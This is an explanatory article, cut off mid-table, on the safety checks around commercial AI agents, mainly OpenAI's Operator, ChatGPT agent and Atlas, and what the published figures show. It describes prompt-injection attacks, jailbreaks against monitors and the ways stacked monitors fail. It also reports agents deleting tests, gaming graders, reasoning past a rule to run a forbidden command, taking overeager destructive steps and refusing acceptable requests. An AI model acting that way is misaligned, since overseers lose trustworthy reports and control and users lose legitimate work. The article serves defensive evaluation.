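# Guard stacks in commercial AI agents: what their designers disclosed and how the figures have held up

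## What is a guard stack, and how is its performance measured?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by clicking through a shop's website, running commands in a shell (a text window for controlling a computer), or reading and sending email. A guard stack is the set of checks that a company puts around the model, separate from anything the model learned in training. Some checks are monitors, which are models or classifiers that watch what the agent reads or does and can warn, pause or block. Others are approvers, which are models that decide in a person's place whether a proposed step may go ahead. OpenAI's browser agent Operator had a guard stack when it appeared in January 2025, and so do current coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The companies publish performance figures for these systems, but a percentage may describe the model alone, one check,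 or the model and all its checks together.

### How an agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent runs, and other agents work in much the same way. The software assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is an instruction for the software to carry out one action, such as a click, a command or a web request. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model returns a final message. One request can set off hundreds of rounds, and the main product is often the files the agent changed.

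The model produces only text. Ordinary software turns that text into an action, so a check can always run between the request and its execution. A weakness of the loop is that whatever the tools return, including a stranger's web page or email, enters the same prompt as the user's own words.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a model that won't describe a misdeed may still commit it. *AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful agent tasks, found that models refused more often when the same kinds of task came as plain chat. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then asked for things each field's rules forbid. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. In some runs, a model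 refused in writing while also making the forbidden call. When the instructions urged the models to use their tools, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with such a call, compared with 7% of Sonnet 4.5's.

The benchmark scored only the final message, so a model that fetched the records and then declined counts as a contradiction. That makes part of this result less damning, as does the fact that Sonnet 4.5's lead came mostly from not calling the tools. But a late refusal comes after the agent has made the tool call, and the call does the damage.

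Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, ran a similar comparison on five modestly sized open models. Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. The tool versions of the prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed as well as the access to tools. The team also strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal, but unsafe calls nearly vanished only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. Neither study covers the current flagship models, which may be better at refusing the same requests when they have tools.

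Even perfect refusals would not prevent the many agent failures in which the user asked for nothing harmful. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, point out that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval rule as one more obstacle. A separate model that only judges the action is not under that pressure. Cartagena and Teixeira also tested fixed rules outside the model that blocked forbidden calls and removed private data from tool results. They detected no drop in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, but the share of runs that leaked private data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

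### Four sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the risks by whether the user, the model or the website is at fault. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides the risks from the model into overeagerness, honest mistakes and goals of its own. Combining the two lists, and merging overeagerness with honest mistakes, gives four sources of risk: the user, the website, the model's overeagerness or mistakes, and the model's own goals.

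A user may have harmful aims. In OpenAI's example, someone asks the agent to order regulated chemicals to a home address.

The agent may make a mistake, such as sending an email to the wrong person. It may also be overeager, which means it takes a harmful step in trying to help, beyond what the user authorised. For example, a programmer asks it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project) and it deletes the ones on the shared server, when the programmer may have meant only those on their own machine.

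In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, to divert it from the user's task to the attacker's. For example, an agent checking its user's inbox might open an email containing such instructions and follow them.

Lastly, a model may pursue ends of its own. In an everyday example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests instead. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with that model) lists edited and deleted tests among the behaviours found in training, along with attempts to satisfy the presumed grading criteria instead of the task. It is debatable whether this amounts to a goal or only a bad habit. The card reports no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals, and when Anthropic described auto mode, it wrote that it did not then see models pursuing their own goals in practice. OpenAI's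 Operator card uses "misaligned model" in a milder sense, to mean a model that makes a harmful mistake.

Anthropic argues that the remedy in every case is to block the action, but the way to detect the danger varies. A scan for hostile text finds nothing when the agent is merely overeager, and a confirmation prompt does little to stop a user who wants the harm done.

### Where a check can sit

The earliest guard in the stack is a classifier that scans incoming content, such as a web page, file or email, for planted instructions before the text reaches the agent. After a detection, Claude Code's auto mode adds a warning and lets the agent read on. PromptGuard, another detection tool, discards the whole document, including anything the agent needed from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which an agent running on a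 small model behind PromptGuard finished the user's task 16.19% of the time under one kind of attack. The same model finished 61.86% of its tasks when it was not under attack.

A monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. This would have helped in a case described in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, in which the model argued in writing that it need not follow a rule, then fetched a website with a command its instructions forbade. The command alone might have looked like an ordinary web request. A fluent rationalisation can expose a violation, but it can also persuade the monitor to allow it, so the approver in auto mode never receives the agent's reasoning.

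The next guards check the proposed action, after the model has requested a tool call and before the software runs it. They can include fixed rules and an approver that weighs the call against what the user asked for. Auto mode and Codex Auto-review both work at this point.

A human confirmation puts a person in the same place. It works best for catching mistakes, provided the person reads the prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of these prompts, though that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are presumably harmless. Confirmation also depends on what triggers the prompt. In Operator, the model had to recognise when confirmation was needed, so the safeguard depended partly on the model's training.

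The last position is the sandbox, a set of limits the operating system enforces on which files and networks the agent can reach. In its account of running Codex, OpenAI distinguishes the sandbox, which sets where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, from the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* favours fixed limits like these, arguing that manipulation and misdirection routinely defeat guardrails built from prompts or model judges. However, the limits are blunt, so an agent allowed to edit a folder can also ruin its contents.

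Training changes how the model itself behaves, so it is not part of the guard stack. A company can tighten, replace or switch off a guard without changing the model. The same model may have no guards at all when run through different software.

### Measuring a check

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, and an approver judges every action. The approver stops 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

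| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the check catches, here 90%. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share it lets through, here 10%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it blocks, here 1%. Precision is the share of blocks that were correct, here 9 out of about 109, or roughly 8%. More than nine in ten blocks are therefore mistaken, even though the check's recall and false-alarm rate look good.

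The cause is the rarity of danger. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at one in a thousand, harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 47%.

Designers therefore work hard to reduce false alarms, which usually means missing more dangerous actions. On its own, the fast first stage of the approver in Claude Code's auto mode missed 6.6% of 52 real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. When a slower second stage reviewed the blocks, misses rose to 17% and false alarms fell to 0.4%. At the hypothetical rate of one dangerous action in a thousand, only about one block in six would be correct, even with both stages. That may be tolerable in auto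 mode, where a blocked agent looks for another way to do the job, but it would be much less tolerable if every block required a person's attention.

Precision also depends on the mix of attacks and ordinary cases in the test set. The monitor that watched Operator's screen for prompt injection scored 99% recall and 90% precision on a set built around 77 attack attempts. OpenAI separately reported that it flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3%. If one screen in 10,000 carried an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each attack it detected, and its precision would be about 3%.

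The choice of denominator causes a similar problem. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the approver. The approver denied 7 of the remaining 720, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed but 0.07% of all actions.

### The model, one check and the whole stack

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the agent and its safeguards. Companies also publish the rate for the model with its safeguards switched off, and mixing the two rates can reverse a ranking. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and, according to VentureBeat, 0.5% of the time with them. Attacks on the newer Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without safeguards, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved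 browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded across 129 scenarios with them. Opus 5 was far stronger under the same conditions, but it would look weaker if its rate without safeguards were compared with Opus 4.8's rate with them.

The safeguards behind a "with safeguards" figure also vary. For the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its first safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

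A figure for a single check measures something different again. The Operator monitor's recall is the share of attacks it detected, whether or not the agent would have fallen for them, so a 1% miss rate is not a 1% attack success rate. Operator ignored the one attempt the monitor missed. OpenAI measured the Operator model's 23% susceptibility, after training and other mitigations, on 31 other scenarios, chosen because earlier versions had failed them.

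Readers can't calculate a stack's failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of its parts unless those failures are independent. Suppose a model gives way to 20% of attacks and a monitor misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both, but if every attack the monitor misses also fools the model, 10% do. Anthropic has reason to hope that auto mode is closer to the lower figure, because its approver never reads the hostile text that misled the agent, but only a test of the complete stack can show whether it is.

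The result of such a test still depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and on which surface. For Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th; with safeguards, the later figure was still 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. If each attempt on the graphical interface had been an independent draw at 17.8%, the success rate would have passed 80% within ten attempts, so some situations must be much harder to break than others, and an average over attempts does not show which. From the same data, reports that count scenarios broken at least once give higher numbers than reports that count successful attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 instead gives a robustness score, where higher is better, for attacks OpenAI already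 knew about on a single surface. Subtracting that score from 100 does not make it comparable to Anthropic's attack success rates for Opus 4.5 in the browser, which come from an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts to the defence, with 100 attempts per environment.

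## How do OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent watch for attacks, mistakes and misuse?

Operator is a good first case because OpenAI published separate figures for the model and for the monitor that watched it. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented the agent in January as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States. Operator worked in its own remote browser. The software sent the model screenshots, and the model replied with clicks, scrolling and typing, so it could use almost any website a person could. Because the model worked from screenshots, any text on the screen could influence it.

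OpenAI decided what needed guarding by rating both users' tasks and the actions that carry them out on how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. In the task of buying shoes, for example, searching for them needs no safeguard, but completing the purchase does. OpenAI ruled out a few tasks altogether, such as trading stocks. It then sorted the risks into harmful tasks, model mistakes and prompt injections.

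OpenAI's staff first attacked a version of the agent that had no safeguards, stepping in before it could do damage. Outside testers in twenty countries then attacked a version with the first safeguards in place. Because the agent could reach the live internet, OpenAI advised these testers to avoid tasks that might cause real harm, and some built mock websites and inboxes to test it on. OpenAI concedes that the testers' findings may therefore not capture the worst cases.

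### Refusing harmful tasks

The first defence against a malicious user is the model's training. In OpenAI's internal tests, Operator refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activity, 97% of those involving prohibited financial activity, and every search for sensitive personal data. The harmful request came either at the start of a conversation or partway through.

This caution also led Operator to refuse many acceptable requests. On the standard test OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, it accepted only 55% of such requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

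Two further safeguards lie outside the model. The software stops Operator from visiting some websites associated with illicit activity, and OpenAI uses automated and human review to find abusive users. The review happens after the fact, so it can't undo an order already placed, but it can lead to a ban before the user places another. OpenAI published no performance figures for either safeguard, so the refusal rates describe only the model.

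### Catching mistakes: confirmations and watch mode

To find out how often an unguarded model goes wrong, OpenAI gave it 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong food order. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of errors like these five could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

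OpenAI's main remedy was to train the model to ask for confirmation before finalising an action that affects the outside world, such as sending an email or deleting a batch of messages. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the model, relying on its own judgement, asked in 92% of the cases that called for it.

OpenAI also states that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain how it calculated this. The two figures are close, which suggests that OpenAI assumed users would notice an error when asked to confirm. That assumption is plausible when the confirmation shows an obviously wrong recipient, but less so when it shows a reminder set for the wrong day. OpenAI didn't publish how often the agent asked unnecessarily, which matters because people who see many needless prompts may stop reading them.

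OpenAI trained Operator to decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whether to accept a job application, rather than ask the user for approval. The model declined 94% of such tasks in a synthetic test set. Operator asks the user to take over the browser to enter passwords and payment details. OpenAI says that Operator neither collects nor takes screenshots of what the user types during a takeover.

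Watch mode covers sites where a mistake could be especially serious, such as email. The software pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and the user can resume the task when they return. Unlike a confirmation, this doesn't depend on the model recognising that a step is risky. However, the software can detect only whether the user is present and active, not whether they are following what the agent does. OpenAI reported no test of how many errors people caught in watch mode.

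OpenAI describes confirmations, watch mode and refusals of risky tasks as "speed bumps" that also hinder attackers. If a hostile page causes the agent to try to send an email, the user may still see a request to approve it. But that request depends on the same model that has just followed the attacker's instructions. OpenAI reports the 92% recall for its set of risky tasks but no equivalent figure for an agent under attack. Watch mode is more robust here because a misled model can't skip it.

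### Detecting prompt injection

OpenAI tested the model's resistance to prompt injection on 31 scenarios that had worked against earlier versions. A program checked whether the model followed the planted instructions. OpenAI found the model susceptible 62% of the time with no safeguards, 47% with prompting alone, and 23% in its final version. These figures exclude any effect of the monitor.

The 23% rate is a poor guide to how often an ordinary attack on the web would have worked, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already caused failures. The fall from 62% is more informative, since both rates come from the same scenarios. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept these scenarios out of the material it used to improve the model, and if it didn't, the improvement on unfamiliar attacks could be smaller. A manual review of the final model's failures found only one truly concerning case, which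 the monitor caught and watch mode also covered. This is the closest OpenAI came to a result for all the layers together, because it published no attack success rate for the complete system.

When the monitor detects a possible prompt injection on the screen, it pauses the agent and warns the user, who decides whether to continue the task. The monitor caught all but one of 77 attack attempts, a recall of 99%. With so few attempts, the true miss rate on similar attacks could be as high as about 7%.

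The monitor's final score may matter less than how quickly OpenAI could update it. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Few companies could retrain and retest an agent that fast, which is a strong argument for a separate monitor. But OpenAI reached 99% after adjusting the monitor to those attacks, so its recall is probably closer to 79% for the first users who meet an attack its designers haven't seen.

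The monitor falsely flagged about one harmless screen in 300. If each task involved 50 screens and false alarms were independent, about 15% of harmless tasks would be interrupted at least once. The real share is probably lower, because successive screens look alike and false alarms would tend to cluster in the same tasks.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published a screenshot of what appears to be one such false alarm. A user had asked for a meme with the caption "I can assist with any user request". Operator paused and warned that the caption might conflict with the user's instructions. According to Willison, the policy researcher Miles Brundage had shared the screenshot within three days of launch. The user could dismiss the warning with one click, so a false alarm caused little delay, but someone who has seen several could also dismiss a warning about a real attack.

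The main figures for the January 2025 version divide as follows:

| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing illicit tasks | 97% | Model |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 92% | Model |
| Declining high-risk tasks | 94% | Model |
| Following planted instructions in 31 scenarios | 23% | Model |
| Detecting 77 injection attempts | 99% recall, 90% precision | Monitor |
| Flagging harmless screens | 46 of 13,704 | Monitor |

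In March 2025, OpenAI let selected developers build the Operator model into their own products. It kept the checks for prompt injection and sensitive websites, which warned developers early about suspicious instructions. But developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions and run it outside a browser, where a successful attack could reach files on a computer. OpenAI recommended isolated environments and human oversight, which developers had to provide themselves.

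### A new model behind the same monitor

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's GPT-4o-based model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the new version refused every illicit and prohibited financial task in the tests. It wrongly refused 13% of acceptable agent tasks, down from 30%. Confirmation recall rose from 92% to 94%, and the model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set.

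Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%. That is a difference of about one scenario in a set of 31, so it is weak evidence that the new model resisted attacks better.

One of the larger improvements also needs a correction. On StrongREJECT, a public test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals), OpenAI reports 0.97 for the new version and 0.37 for the old one. In January, however, OpenAI reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for plain GPT-4o, so it may have copied GPT-4o's score into the later comparison by mistake. The two documents also use different names for the metric, so even 0.66 may not be directly comparable with 0.97.

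OpenAI left the prompt-injection monitor unchanged and called it the "primary layer of defense", but reported no new recall for it. The old recall should still hold for the same attacks, because the monitor reads the screen, which doesn't depend on which model is operating the browser. But OpenAI took the 77 test attempts from red-teaming sessions with the earlier agent, and attackers might use different attacks against the o3 version. The old recall is only weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch those.

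### What ChatGPT agent added

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), it combined Operator's visual browser with a text-only browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors for reading data from services such as Gmail. Before the agent could act on one of those services, the user had to log in through the browser.

The combination gave attackers more opportunities. A connector could bring private email into a conversation where the agent was also reading a stranger's website, and the agent now had more ways to send information out. OpenAI acknowledged that, even with the added safeguards, the product's overall risk was higher than Operator's.

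OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists several limits that don't require anyone to recognise an attack. The terminal could only fetch data, and only images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations so that an injected instruction couldn't extract anything from it. It also kept watch mode from Operator. Once the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, it needed supervision for the rest of the task.

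OpenAI also lists watch mode as a safeguard against users who ask for something harmful. These users won't step in to prevent harm they want, but requiring someone to watch each task might still limit large-scale abuse.

The card gives test results for the new agent and both versions of Operator. Higher scores are better in every row below, and all figures are for the model without the monitors.

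| Test | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, text browser | not given | not given | 99.5% |
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisting theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Resisting theft of data the agent must first fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Asking for confirmation when needed | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
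| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The text-browser test used synthetic examples, including attempts to steal data, while the visual-browser tests drew on attacks that testers had found. The gap between 99.5% and 95% therefore may not mean the text browser was safer.

ChatGPT agent was better than either version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser. Against data theft, it was better than the GPT-4o version but worse than the o3 version it replaced. When an attack required the agent to fetch private data, it failed 33% of the time, compared with 25% for o3 Operator. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in these tests, so some of the gap could be chance. VentureBeat compared the new agent only with the GPT-4o version and presented all three visual-browser results as security improvements after red-team discoveries. Two of the three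 are not improvements over o3 Operator.

The system card contains much less about the monitors than its predecessor did. OpenAI says it deployed multiple automated monitors and filters against prompt injection and could update them rapidly, but gives no recall, precision or false-alarm rate. Without these figures, the 33% is hard to interpret. If the monitors caught 99% of the attacks that fooled the model, as the old monitor did on its test set, about one attempt in 300 would get past both. If they caught only 79%, it would be about one in 14. Confirmations, watch mode and the network limits would reduce either rate further, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell by how much.

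Confirmation recall was about the same for all three agents. OpenAI reported 92% and 94% for the two Operators in their own documents but slightly lower scores in this table, so the fair comparison is between the scores in the table. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures came from the evaluation itself. ChatGPT agent did better on the most consequential actions. In the tests, it asked for confirmation before every financial transaction, every change of document permissions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

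These confirmations partly compensate for the weaker refusals in the last row. An agent that wrongly agrees to transfer money will probably still ask the user to confirm first. This protects a user who made an ambiguous request but doesn't stop one who intends fraud.

OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might reveal private data by mistake, and it passed all eight. Eight tasks are too few to give much confidence, since an agent that failed one such task in ten would still pass all eight about 43% of the time.

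### The two-tier monitor and biological misuse

ChatGPT agent had another monitoring system, whose figures are easy to mistake for the missing figures on prompt injection. In one passage, VentureBeat describes a first tier with 96% recall that "flags suspicious content" and a second with 84% recall that checks the flagged content for actual threats. A reader could reasonably take this for a general filter against attacks on the agent.

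The two-tier system targets biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the first tier is a fast classifier that decides whether content concerns biology. Whatever it flags goes to a reasoning model, which decides whether the content belongs to a prohibited part of OpenAI's list of biological threats. A web page that told the agent to forward the user's email would not concern biology, so it would never reach the second tier. VentureBeat's article describes the biological purpose correctly in a later passage.

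OpenAI built the system because it had decided to treat ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm and called the decision a precaution. The two tiers ran on all the agent's traffic and checked user messages, calls to external tools and final answers.

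The published results for the two tiers are:

| | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% | Content resembling ordinary traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult biological cases |

A dangerous passage is blocked only if both tiers flag it. Suppose both recalls apply to the same dangerous content, and the second tier catches the same share of what the first passes on as it caught in its own test. The combined recall is then

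0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804,

so the system would miss about 20% of dangerous passages. The result depends little on whether the two tiers tend to miss the same cases. If their misses never overlapped, the combined recall would be 79.8%, and if they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 83.8%.

The second tier can't raise recall, because it checks only what the first has flagged. If an alarm from either tier could block a passage, the same figures would give a recall of about 99.4%, assuming the tiers' errors are independent, but the system would then block every harmless conversation that the first tier classified as biology. The first tier reduces how much text the computationally intensive reasoning model has to process. Its false alarms use some computation, while those of the second tier can block a legitimate user. On the difficult test set, about 35% of the second tier's flags were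 wrong.

The 80% is still a poor estimate of how much dangerous material the system stopped in practice. OpenAI built the second test partly from borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version of the monitor, so recall on more ordinary requests may well have been higher. The first test measured whether the classifier recognised biology in general. The classifier might recognise openly dangerous biology more easily, but a request disguised to avoid biological language would be harder to recognise.

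A malicious user would also have to get past more than one check. OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse, and it responded safely 87.9% of the time to difficult prompts from experts with biosafety-relevant doctorates. OpenAI also argues that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of questions, giving the company time to detect and ban the user. If each question had an independent 20% chance of evading the monitors, three in a row would all evade them less than 1% of the time. The argument fails if someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on question after question, so OpenAI concentrated its testing on universal jailbreaks.

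In those tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI had given the institute access to the monitors' reasoning and the text of the policies, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, and says it patched all seven. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which would get an attacker past some layers but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in comparable ways.

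In a separate exercise, 16 biology-trained testers made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The exercise covered only biology, although VentureBeat describes these submissions as ranging from prompt injections to attempts to extract biological information. Other organisations tested prompt injection, and OpenAI withheld the details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers. It also didn't publish the number of successful attacks, though that number would not have revealed how the attacks worked.

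OpenAI has since retired the product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work launched in July 2026 as OpenAI discontinued its separate Atlas browser.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the safeguards in the successor's remote browser. The agent still asks before payments, bookings and other steps that are hard to reverse. By default, it also asks before visiting a new website, though users can let ChatGPT judge the address and interrupt them only if it seems unsafe. Another model checks sign-in requests for signs of phishing before the user enters a password. The description does not include watch mode, which would fit poorly with a browser that keeps working after the user has closed their computer.

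## How have the defences of OpenAI's browser agents held up since launch?

In February 2025, less than a month after Operator's launch, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an attack past its safeguards, and Willison reported that the agent leaked a private email address. One success doesn't show how often such attacks work, and the monitor's 99% recall doesn't show how well it would detect new attacks.

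Following the figures from there is difficult. After ChatGPT agent, OpenAI changed the products, the models and the tests.

### Hardening Atlas with an automated attacker

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Macs in October 2025. Its agent mode clicked and typed in the user's own browser, whereas Operator had worked in a remote one. Unless the user chose a logged-out mode, the agent could reach sites where they were already signed in. An attacker who took control of the agent might be able to forward private email, send money or delete files.

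OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update from that December. The update followed OpenAI's discovery of a new class of attacks using its own automated attacker, a language model trained to hijack the browser agent. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds so that it gradually does more of what worked.

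OpenAI's attacker drafts a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which predicts the browser agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this prediction to revise the draft, repeating the process for several rounds before settling on a final attack. It can learn from the reasoning why an attempt failed, whereas outsiders would see only the failure because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

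OpenAI trained an automated attacker with reinforcement learning, partly because the method can cope with rewards that come only after a long series of steps, as they do in many harmful tasks. The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

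OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the successful attacks, and studies them to find weaknesses in the monitors, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards. By the time it described the update, it had given the retrained agent to every Atlas user. It can also put attacks from real attackers through the same process.

This loop tests whether the attacker can still find an attack that works, which gives engineers specific failures to fix but doesn't measure how often the agent fails. OpenAI didn't publish how often the attacker succeeded before or after the update, how much computing each success took, or how often the retrained agent refused legitimate work. It also gave no detection or false-alarm rate for the updated safeguards and didn't say whether the simulator included them. The resignation letter could therefore be a failure of the model alone or of the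 model and its monitors together.

A before-and-after attack success rate would be the most informative of the missing figures, provided OpenAI measured it with an attacker it hadn't used in training. An agent can learn to resist one attacker's methods but still be vulnerable to another's.

OpenAI later ran GPT-Red, a newer automated attacker, against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of a set of injection scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues (2025). These scenarios differed from the ones in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers. Software can make far more attempts than people can, so some of that gap may reflect effort more than skill. The result still suggests that people can overlook most of the situations in which an agent is vulnerable, which matters for Operator's monitor test because human testers supplied its attacks.

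OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. It advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out where possible, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad instructions such as asking it to take whatever action their email needs. Staying logged out limits what the agent can do if an attack fools it, but doesn't make the agent less likely to be fooled.

### Why OpenAI doubts that filters can recognise the best attacks

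OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) makes limiting the damage an attack can do a general principle. It argues against relying on "AI firewalling", in which a filter between the agent and the outside world classifies incoming content as malicious or ordinary.

Early injections could be as simple as a direct command on a web page, and newer models are better at ignoring these. According to OpenAI, the most effective real-world attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. A malicious request in an email may look much like a legitimate one, and telling them apart can depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the sender has the authority they claim. A filter for such attacks would in effect have to detect lies, often without the necessary context.

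OpenAI's example is an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing, it extracted an employee's name and address from the user's email 50% of the time. That rate is for one attack combined with one user request, which told ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant. OpenAI had advised Atlas users to avoid such broad requests, so the attack would probably have worked less often with a narrower one.

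OpenAI doesn't say whether a filter scanned the email during this test, so the 50% figure shows that the attack could fool ChatGPT, but not that it could get past a filter. OpenAI gives no figures for its broader claim that filters usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind.

OpenAI made this claim even though its own monitor had caught all but one of 77 injection attempts. Both can be true if those attempts were easier to recognise than the attacks the company now has in mind. The criticism also applies less to a monitor that can check the user's request, because it has some of the missing context. If the user wanted a meeting summary, for example, an instruction to send someone's home address to a stranger should look suspicious. A planted request that fits the user's task is harder to catch.

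OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker will believe some customers who lie, so the employer also uses software that caps refunds and flags likely phishing emails. An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent, which OpenAI calls a source, and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, which it calls a sink. A browser agent can't avoid reading strangers' text, but its designers can restrict what it does afterwards.

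OpenAI's main example of such a restriction is Safe Url, which is designed to detect when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for permission to send it, or blocks it and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI applied the same mechanism to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. Apps that the agent creates in ChatGPT run in a sandbox that can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent.

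Safe Url has to detect when information is about to leave the conversation, which is easier than judging whether an email is honest. It addresses only leaks, so it would do little about the resignation letter, where the message itself caused the damage. In that case the user depends on the ordinary confirmation before the agent sends an email. OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate for Safe Url in this account, so it's unclear how much protection it adds or how often it interrupts harmless work.

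OpenAI also changed its description of which defence matters most. In May 2025, it described the monitor as Operator's primary layer of defence. By March 2026, it credited the model's training with stopping most of the attacks it knew of and presented Safe Url as the safeguard for the rest. That assessment cannot include attacks that succeeded without OpenAI noticing.

### Injection results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

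If training now stops most attacks, the model's own failure rate matters more than it did for Operator. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, with Sol as the flagship and Terra and Luna as cheaper alternatives. It includes results for known attacks that arrive through connectors, and for stronger attacks on web search and function calling (the model's use of software tools). The scores are the share of attacks each model resisted:

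| Attacks | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
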